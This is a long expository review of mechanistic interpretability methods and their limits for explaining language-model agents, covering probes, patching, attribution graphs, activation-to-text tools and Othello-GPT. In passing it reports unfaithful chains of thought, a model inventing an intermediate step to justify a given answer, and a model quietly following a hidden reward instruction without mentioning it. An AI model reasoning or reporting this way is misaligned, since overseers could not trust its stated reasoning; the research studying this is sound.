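# What interpretability can and cannot yet explain about how language models represent their environment and decide

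## The methods and what counts as an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what neural networks do by studying the numbers the networks compute internally. Most current work concerns large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers design the training process but don't write the procedures a model learns from it, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how a finished model adds two numbers or why it refuses a request.

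*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several AI companies and universities, defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms for a practical purpose. That purpose could be predicting the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or another goal such as controlling it more precisely. By this definition, an explanation must be useful in one of these ways, not just plausible.

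Most of the field's successes have been in explaining the next word a model produces after a short prompt. Language models now also work as agents that browse websites, write and run code, or operate other software over many steps. When an agent goes wrong, people want to know what the model represented about its surroundings, why it chose its action, and where the error began. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues found very little interpretability work on such systems, and most of it concerned toy environments or static settings.

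### From text to action

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads carry information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier token and brings over a weighted mixture of their contents. The feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

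Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In simplified form, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues write in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook,

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is whatever that layer computes. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus one contribution from every layer, which is why it makes sense to ask how much a particular part contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It produces one token, adds it to the input and starts again. The numbers it computes along the way for a given input are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed.

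An agent is a model plus what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, a program that calls the model repeatedly. In a maze, for example, the harness gives the model an observation, such as a corridor with a door to the north. The model's input also includes a memory, which is the record of earlier steps and perhaps some saved notes. The model may write out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it names an action, such as going north. The harness carries out the action in the environment, which is whatever the agent acts on and observes, and the result becomes the next observation. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action, here the probabilities that the model gives to the possible actions.

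Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's chain of thought did not fully match the process that produced its answer, so a chain of thought needs testing like any other explanation. One test is resampling, in which researchers repeatedly restart the model from some point in a recorded run, often after editing the record, and count the outcomes. Resampling can show that a sentence or an observation affects the outcome, but researchers need the activations to study what happens inside the model.

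### Reading a state and changing it

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns from activations a researcher has labeled and then predicts the label for new ones. Suppose that the maze agent's residual stream had only two numbers instead of thousands. A researcher records it at the end of many observations and finds that it averages (2, 1) when the door is open and (0, 1) when the door is closed. The averages differ by (2, 0), so the probe direction is (1, 0), and the halfway point along it is 1. The probe therefore predicts that the door is open when the first number exceeds 1, as it does in a new activation of (1.6, 0.4).

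Information is readable if a probe can recover it in this way. A common score for probes is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen open door a higher number than a randomly chosen closed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A high AUC can mislead. If the open doors in the data were mostly in well-lit rooms, the probe may be detecting the lighting instead. With thousands of numbers per activation and only a few hundred examples, training can also find a direction that separates the labels by chance. Even a probe that does detect whether the door is open may have found information that the model never uses, which van Duijn and colleagues call the causal gap. Sharkey and colleagues would therefore use probes only to generate hypotheses, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical methods, describes the usual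 routine as a probe followed by a causal test. A failed probe doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, since the model may hold it in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

Steering is one such causal test. The researcher chooses a vector and a strength, adds the vector to the activations at that strength while the model runs, and watches the behaviour. In the maze, subtracting 2 along the probe direction turns (1.6, 0.4) into (−0.4, 0.4), which the probe classifies as closed. That change in the probe's reading follows from arithmetic alone, so it takes a separate experiment to find out whether the agent now acts as if the door were closed, for instance by searching for a key.

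The steered value of −0.4 in that experiment is below the closed-door average of 0, and a larger push could put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. Any odd behaviour there may only reflect damage. Steering with a random vector of the same length is a sensible control. If steering does work, it shows that the state can affect the action, but the model may still rely on something else when nobody intervenes.

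Activation patching avoids invented values by taking them from another run. The researcher needs two inputs that differ in one respect. On the clean one the model does the thing under study; on the corrupted one it does not. The researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour comes back:

effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

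Here P is the probability of the behaviour. Suppose the agent goes north with probability 0.9 when the text describes the door as "open" and 0.1 when it describes it as "closed". If copying the residual stream at that word, at layer 10, from the "open" run into the "closed" run raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7, the effect is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, which means that most of the difference between the two runs passes through the residual stream at that word and layer.

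Patching cannot reveal anything about what the two runs share. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of prompts that ask for the capitals of France and Italy. Patching between them can locate what makes the model answer Paris rather than Rome, but not what makes it answer with a city at all. Patching is also slow because testing each component exactly takes another pass through the model, so researchers often screen components with a faster approximation.

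Researchers can patch many components and the connections between them to assemble a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. They call a circuit faithful if the model behaves the same way when they disable everything outside it. Circuits have a poor record on faithfulness. According to Sharkey and colleagues, faithfulness scores depend on how the researcher disables the rest of the model, and a circuit that matches the model's average behaviour on a task can match it badly on any one example. This is a serious weakness for explaining agents, because researchers often need to explain a single run that went wrong.

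### Features and the connections between them

Probes, steering and patching all start from a concept or contrast that the researcher has picked. Sparse autoencoders draw candidates from the model's own activations. The reason for them is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers in a vector, so long as only a few are active at once. Each concept gets its own direction, and the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to undo the overlap:

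c = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec c + b_dec

It turns the activation x into a much longer list c, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list as x̂. The W and b terms are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁

so it penalises bad reconstructions and also penalises the use of many entries at once, with λ setting the balance. Each entry of c has a direction that goes with it, and if that direction corresponds to a recognisable concept, researchers call it a feature. For the maze agent the output might be one feature at strength 1.6 and another at 0.4. A person or a language model then looks through the inputs on which the first feature is strongest and labels it "open door".

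The labels are the weak point. Training does not reward a feature for having a meaning. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a label can predict when a feature is active but name only something that tends to accompany what the feature does. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an older language model, in which people gave quite different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from.

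The reconstruction also loses information. When researchers put the output of an autoencoder with 16 million entries back into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Training data also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chat data had it. So failing to find a feature for a concept is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

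A list of active features also falls far short of explaining how the model got from its input to its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* to supply the missing connections. An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others as the model went from one prompt to one output token.

1. The researchers train a stand-in for the model's feed-forward layers, made of sparse features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to all the later ones. For an 18-layer test model, the version with the stand-in picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.
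2. For the particular prompt under study, they add correction terms, called error nodes, and hold the attention weights at the values that the original model computed. The outputs now match exactly.
3. They calculate the strength of each arrow as the activity of the source feature times the weight of its connection to the target. The input to any feature is the sum of its incoming arrows.
4. They prune. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and costs about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounts for.

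The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the stand-in may reach the same outputs by other means. Šekrst and Geld describe how Anthropic's researchers tested one such graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph includes an intermediate "Texas" feature. When the researchers suppressed this feature in the original model and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong, the answer should not have changed as predicted. Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best standard available, but note that the features still belong to the stand-in.

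More general tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the stand-in and the original model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but their responses diverged considerably over further layers.

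Because the method freezes attention, it also doesn't explain why a head attended to one position rather than another. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. For a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the graph could not be traced back any further. Agents spend much of their time picking the relevant item out of a long record, so the lack of an explanation for attention is likely to be a bigger problem with them than with short prompts.

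### Descriptions in plain words

Activation-to-text tools remove the labelling step by training language models to describe in words what another model's activations contain. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a model one or more activations and a question to answer about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses no questions and trains two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor uses only that text to produce an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

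The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation. Their tools for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Each tool reads a single layer, so it misses information that is present only in other layers.

This score measures whether the text is enough to identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld object that a text can do that without being a true description, and an experiment supports this. Before the main training, the verbalizer is trained on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two tools for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one trained on such summaries and the other on summaries that Claude was told to make false. The tools ended up explaining 70% and 68% of the variance,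 respectively, although a grader judged 99.3% of the second tool's claims about the text to be wrong. Only 7.6% of the first tool's claims held up. The scores may be close partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word seems to provide much of the information the reconstructor needs.

Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, is more accurate. The same work found that its claims are correct 64% of the time when they are about a text's theme, 28% when they name an entity and 24% when they give a detail. Anyone can check such claims against the text, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, says that errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to catch. It recommends reading the output for themes and confirming it by other means.

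Such a tool's failure to mention a concept is no more reliable than its claims. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed some of their readings by intervention. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 received a hidden instruction indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the tool's description of the activation at one token of the instruction, changed "reward" to "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations at that token. Odd answers became more frequent, and the increase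 was larger than when they added a random vector. They see this as evidence that the tool had captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept the causal link, but point out that the edit would have the same effect if the activation held a stored copy of the instruction or a disposition towards certain outputs. This seems right. The experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but calling it a belief requires further evidence, such as evidence that it also guides other choices for which the reward matters.

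### Four questions

Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers in the field have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Much of the confusion comes from running together four questions that need separate evidence:

- Is the information readable, so that a probe can recover it from the activations?
- Is it causal, so that changing the internal state changes what the agent does?
- Can researchers trace the path from the input, through that state, to the action?
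- Does the finding hold in new settings, such as other tasks, formats or models?

The maze agent shows how each of these questions can have a different answer. Suppose its activation is (x, y) and the later layers turn this into a score, with the agent going north whenever the score is above zero. If the score is 3y − 1, it is 0.2 for both the original activation (1.6, 0.4) and the steered activation (−0.4, 0.4), so the door's state has no effect on the action even though it is perfectly readable from x. If the score is x − 1 instead, the same steering lowers it from 0.6 to −1.4 and the agent stays where it is, so the state is causal.

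We still don't know where the value of x comes from or how it affects the agent's action. It might come from the word "open" in the latest observation, or from a note in memory that the agent unlocked the door ten steps ago. Later layers might weigh x against the agent's goal, or the direction might simply make the word "north" more likely, whatever lies to the north. The steering result is consistent with all of these possibilities, but they would lead to different mistakes. For example, an agent that relies on the old note will walk into a door that someone has since shut.

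Suppose patching shows that the path runs from the word in the observation. The researcher then moves to a second maze, where the harness presents each room as a table. The averages there are (0.8, 2) for open doors and (−1.2, 2) for closed ones. The direction still separates them perfectly, so the AUC stays at 1, but with the old threshold of 1 the probe classifies nearly every door as closed. If the later layers still compute x − 1, the agent will also stop in front of most open doors. In a worse case, the direction itself would change and the AUC would fall too.

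A result can be correct for one model and one task but of little use elsewhere. Sharkey and colleagues add a practical test of whether a method beats simpler alternatives on a realistic task that was not chosen to favor it. Few interpretability methods had passed this test when they wrote.

### Why agents are harder

Researchers have tended to study tasks that are easy to define and break into parts. Sharkey and colleagues call this streetlight interpretability, after the habit of searching where the light is good. A typical task has a fixed prompt, and the model does all the computation of interest in one pass. With agents, the prompt changes as they act, and the computation of interest spans many passes.

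An agent's context changes at every step, because each action and its result are added to it. Patching requires two runs that differ in only one respect, and this is rarely still true of an agent's runs after the first different action. If one copy of the maze agent goes north and the other goes east, they see different rooms from then on. Aghzal and colleagues list several such assumptions that interpretability methods make and that don't hold for agents. The environment also complicates explanation, because the same computation inside the model can succeed one day and fail the next if somebody has shut a door in between.

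Errors also build up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will finish a 50-step task without error in only 36% of runs. False alarms accumulate in the same way. A probe that raises a false alarm on 1% of steps will, if the alarms are independent, flag 63% of good runs of 100 steps. A failure may also become visible long after the error that caused it. The maze agent may misread a sign at step 4, make sensible moves based on the misreading, and reach a dead end at step 12. Even a careful analysis of the activations at step 12 would then explain a reasonable response to a false record rather than the original misreading.

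There is not always a single decisive step. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that commitment to a plan may form gradually and be spread over many features. Resampling gives a rough way to tell whether one step was decisive. If the maze agent reaches the exit in 80% of restarts from just before step 4 and in 20% of restarts from just after it, that step is mostly responsible for the failure, and its activations are the ones to probe and patch. If the rate falls gradually from 80% to 20% over ten steps, an explanation has to cover all ten.

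## How Claude plans a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) contains one of the clearest traces of a decision from input to output. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. The prompt gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Unlike an agent, the model gives a single answer here, without acting on an environment or observing the results. It still has to make early choices that fit a later one, as agents do, because the words before "rabbit" must lead up to it.

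A model that writes one token at a time could rhyme by improvising, looking for a word that rhymes and makes sense only when it nears the end of the line, or by choosing a rhyme first and writing towards it. The researchers expected it to improvise. Asking the model would not have settled which method it used. When they asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, but its attribution graph for the sum had two parallel paths, one estimating a total near 92 and the other working out that the total ends in 5.

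### Making the graph

The stand-in for the model's feed-forward layers is called a cross-layer transcoder, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. At each layer ℓ it reads the residual stream x_ℓ and computes how active that layer's features are. It then estimates what the original feed-forward network would have written there, using the features of that layer and all the earlier ones:

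a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder and leaves roughly a hundred features active at each token.

The researchers next run the one prompt they want to explain and hold its attention weights and errors fixed. The strength of the arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t is then

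A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activity of the source and w_{s→t} adds up all the direct routes from source to target, through the residual stream and the attention heads. To take made-up numbers, suppose that a feature promoting "rabbit" at the end of the second line receives 1.5 from a feature at the line break (activity 3, weight 0.5), 0.4 from features to do with hunger, and 0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 2.2, so the line break supplied about two thirds of it. The same sum for the line-break feature shows what fed that one, and so on back to the words of the prompt. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the trail stops wherever it reaches one.

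Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. After pruning, according to Ameisen and colleagues, the graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, too many for anyone to take in. The researchers therefore label each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active, then group by hand the features that have related meanings and similar roles. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their published diagrams are subjective simplifications.

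The last step is to test the diagram on the original model. To suppress a group of features, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal activity; to insert one, they switch on features found with another prompt. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring the results, which reduces the risk of adjusting the explanation to fit them. Part of the test is still circular because the intervention holds the earlier layers at chosen values, so effects on features in those layers agree with the graph automatically. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in what the model writes.

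### Two candidates at the line break

Working back from "rabbit", the researchers found an important part of the path on the newline token, before the second line had begun. Features active on the word "it" fed features for the rhyming sound, which fed features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then fed features that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The same model also stored information on line breaks outside poems. For example, features for harmful requests were often active on the newlines after a user's message.

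The first intervention tested where Claude plans the rhyme. The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" that they had found in a different poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it affected the final word only at the newline.

The researchers then tested whether the plan shaped the rest of the line. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features at the newline promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. They also had the model rewrite the whole line under intervention, with 500 samples per experiment, and the line's structure changed along with its last word.

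In a broader test, the researchers took a random sample of 25 poems and inserted "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, the original continuation ended in "peaceful night", and the altered ones ended in "verdant green" and "a lone white rabbit". A more awkward continuation, in a poem about a bot named Claude, was "who tried to be helpful and green". Neither inserted word rhymes with these first lines, so the intervention can override the rhyme. One of the lines shown as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" features represent something closer to the animal than to the word.

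The 70% figure is good evidence that the state at the newline is causal in more than one carefully chosen couplet. It doesn't show how often the model plans when nobody intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They cannot tell whether the model improvised in the other poems or planned words for which the stand-in lacked features.

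Researchers also saw the model work backwards in a more misleading way. When given a target answer to a calculation, it made up an intermediate value in its chain of thought so that the steps would lead to that answer.

### What the trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The couplet shows that this model can plan a rhyme, but it is poor evidence about how the model usually makes decisions.

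Because the attention weights are frozen, the explanation of the couplet is also incomplete. The graph shows that information from the line break reached the end of the next line, but not why an attention head attended to the line break. In another graph, where the model had to give the opposite of "small", a crucial step seems to have worked by changing what attention heads attended to, which the method could not represent.

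The graph may also show a path with too few steps. A cross-layer feature can write directly to any later layer, so the stand-in can replace a chain of several steps with a few direct links and still produce the right output. This has happened in a toy network whose true circuit was known, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged it. Suppressing features in the real model can help reveal the error, since a missing intermediate step would often produce an unexpected result.

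Labour is also a limit. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours per word, explaining just the first word of each action in a 50-step agent run would take 150 hours, even if every prompt were as short as a couplet. An agent's prompts are usually far longer and grow with each step.

### Repeating the work on open models

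In May 2025, Anthropic released an open library for making attribution graphs, so outsiders could try the method on models with public weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, attempted a replication on one simple mechanism. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, published joint replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Other groups can therefore make such graphs, but this doesn't establish whether other models plan their rhymes.

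Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, took it up with five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the weights set by training). Their work is not fully independent, since Ameisen helped lead the original research and Hanna was on an Anthropic fellowship. But they did tighten the definition. In their terms, a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of some word or concept that meets two conditions:

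- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word later than the very next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that prepares for the word.

Showing that a model plans a rhyme requires evidence that its representation of a future word both causes it to write that word later and influences the words in between. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could recover the upcoming numbers because they are highly predictable, but the task takes no planning. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning, but the model would have written "is" in between whatever the capital was, so "Austin" would not have influenced that word.

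The simplest test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". All five models did well when the correct word was "a", which is more common. Only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest always chose "a". In a similar test with subtraction, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

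In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching such features off made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly. Where a model had failed, multiplying the features' activation by five made "an" much more likely, even in the middle-sized models, while boosting random features did not help. The researchers then repeated the test with all other features held fixed, so that the planned word could act only directly on the output. The effects were much weaker, so the plan works largely through intermediate features that promote the right article. The result is small, but it meets both conditions, and the researchers know much of the path from the planned word to the article.

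Hanna and Ameisen got a different result with couplets. They generated 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme. Its usual circuit was closer to improvisation, which Lindsey and colleagues had first expected from Claude. The model began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for an approaching line ending led it to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

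To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the original rhyme at the end of the first line and inserted another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to 40% of cases, so they were planning ahead. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. If the models had chosen those words to prepare for the new rhyme, the words should have made it easier to reach. To check this, the researchers removed the last word, kept steering towards the new rhyme, and compared the altered line with the original. The models reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line. Without steering, the altered lines still led to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

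A line that changes under intervention is not in itself evidence of backward planning, because the Qwen lines changed too. The better evidence for Claude is the graph for "like" and the change of transition when "rabbit" was suppressed, but both come from a single couplet. Running Hanna and Ameisen's comparison on Claude would be useful. Claude may well differ from the Qwen models, because backward planning in prose increased with size among them. In a few circuits in the largest one, features for a word such as "night" seemed to prepare a short phrase like "in the night".

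Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the model is always given the correct preceding words and never has to continue from its own poor choice of "a" or "an". Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might encourage planning more. They also found that planning for articles and for couplets used different circuits, which is evidence against a single planning mechanism that researchers could find once and then monitor everywhere.

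### Words the model does not write

A quicker way to look for unspoken content appeared in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed what they call the Jacobian lens. It asks which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, on average over many contexts. For each layer they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

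The fraction measures how much the final vector at position t′ changes when the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly. The average covers a thousand prompts and all pairs of positions where t′ is at or after t. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers read the words with the highest scores.

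The averaging matters because an activation could affect a word for reasons specific to a single prompt. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, and the J-space consists of the activations that a few of these directions can combine to form.

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed a model's J-space, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without any interruption, though they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the newly added concepts from the J-space undid most of the improvement. This is fairly strong evidence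 that the unspoken words affect what the model does.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. The paper illustrates this by contrasting a mental image, which a person can describe, with the circuits that adjust posture unnoticed. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), see several close similarities to the human case. The two are more alike in function than in construction, since the brain's workspace depends on loops that a transformer lacks within a single pass.

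The lens complements an attribution graph but can't replace it. Finding "rabbit" at a line break would suggest that the model plans to rhyme with it, but the word could also appear because the poem is about a rabbit. The lens can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show how one feature influences another, as the graph's arrows do. It also works only for concepts that fit in one token, though some extensions handle longer ones, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model.

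### Features or single neurons

All the graphs so far depend on learned features, and researchers disagree about whether features are the right parts to use. The obvious alternative is the neuron, a single unit inside a feed-forward network. Each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its current activity and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers turned away from neurons because many neurons respond to unrelated things, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

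Learned features then disappointed some of their supporters. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that teams mapping the same model got different features, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" could be active on text with no logical connection to religion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits with plain neurons and found them as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. The paper also reproduced the Dallas example, finding small groups of neurons that handled the step from city to state.

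In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata's explanation is that both contain a pointed V shape, and the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames. On this view, a neuron starts by responding to one thing and then comes to respond to related things. For example, a neuron in a language model may respond to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

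Cammarata, who counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports about 70% in a random sample of 500, compared with 1.7% of all the model's neurons in Cammarata's 2023 attempt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading this work as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two numbers measure different things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports it with tests of whether short descriptions can predict when a neuron will be active.

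Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also defend neurons as units of analysis, but they judge a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream rather than by what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. They used the Jacobian lens to read such contributions and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Facts were spread over many neurons, though these generally represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

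According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the field's big picture. Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. The loose definition is a weakness because almost any two inputs have something in common if one looks hard enough. Shone and Dunlap's measure is less vulnerable to this problem, though someone must still judge which concepts are unrelated.

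Ameisen and colleagues say their method can use neurons in place of learned features, though they found that cross-layer features gave simpler and more interpretable circuits. For the rhyme, a graph that kept every neuron would have no reconstruction errors, so error nodes would not interrupt the trace, but it would still treat attention as given.

Nanda also worries that an explanation of a neuron may be incomplete. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different, even dangerous, when a neuron for socks is also active. The planning features are a harmless example of this incompleteness. Hanna and Ameisen note that these features seem to just represent the word, whether or not the model is planning to use it. The label "rabbit" could therefore be entirely correct and still not reveal a plan. The feature counts as part of a plan because it is active at the line break and affects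 the words that follow.

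## Whether an agent crossing a grid carries a map

Unlike a model writing a rhyme, an agent moving through a maze may need to represent its surroundings with some kind of map. The question of whether a network can form one from a stream of symbols goes back to work on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without ever giving it the rules or showing it a board.

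In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves gives only the squares played, so working out a disc's current colour requires tracking the later moves that may have flipped it.

After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained on games that all avoided one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

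They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong, little better than the 27% or so they got wrong on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer, got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network and over 25% wrong on the random one.

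To test whether the network used this board, the researchers edited it. They adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed. They did this at every layer from the middle of the network to the end, because they expected that if they edited only one, later layers would still draw on information about the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that were legal on the edited board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach, so the network wasn't just recalling familiar positions.

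### When the probe does the computing

van Duijn and colleagues raise a problem with the first half of this evidence. A non-linear probe may be powerful enough to compute the board itself. If the activations merely preserved the list of moves, a large enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and reconstruct the board, and its accuracy would then be a fact about the probe. The random network is a partial control, since it also preserves some information about the moves and the probe could not turn this into a board. But a trained network might hold the same moves in a form that is easier to compute with.

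Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered this objection by labelling the discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player at each step, instead of black and white. With these labels, linear probes could read the board accurately, and the researchers could control the network's moves by simple vector arithmetic on its activations.

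Some arithmetic shows why the first linear probes failed. Write a disc's owner as +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the player to move as +1 for black and −1 for white. Then

colour = owner × player

where +1 means a black disc. No weighted sum of two such numbers gives their product, so a linear probe can't get the colour from them. A non-linear probe can. The probe that Li and colleagues used therefore seems to have done one step of the computation itself, although the network had done the difficult part. When a non-linear probe beats a linear one, the reason may be the way the researcher posed the question, and the model may still store the answer in a simple form.

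### One board or many local rules

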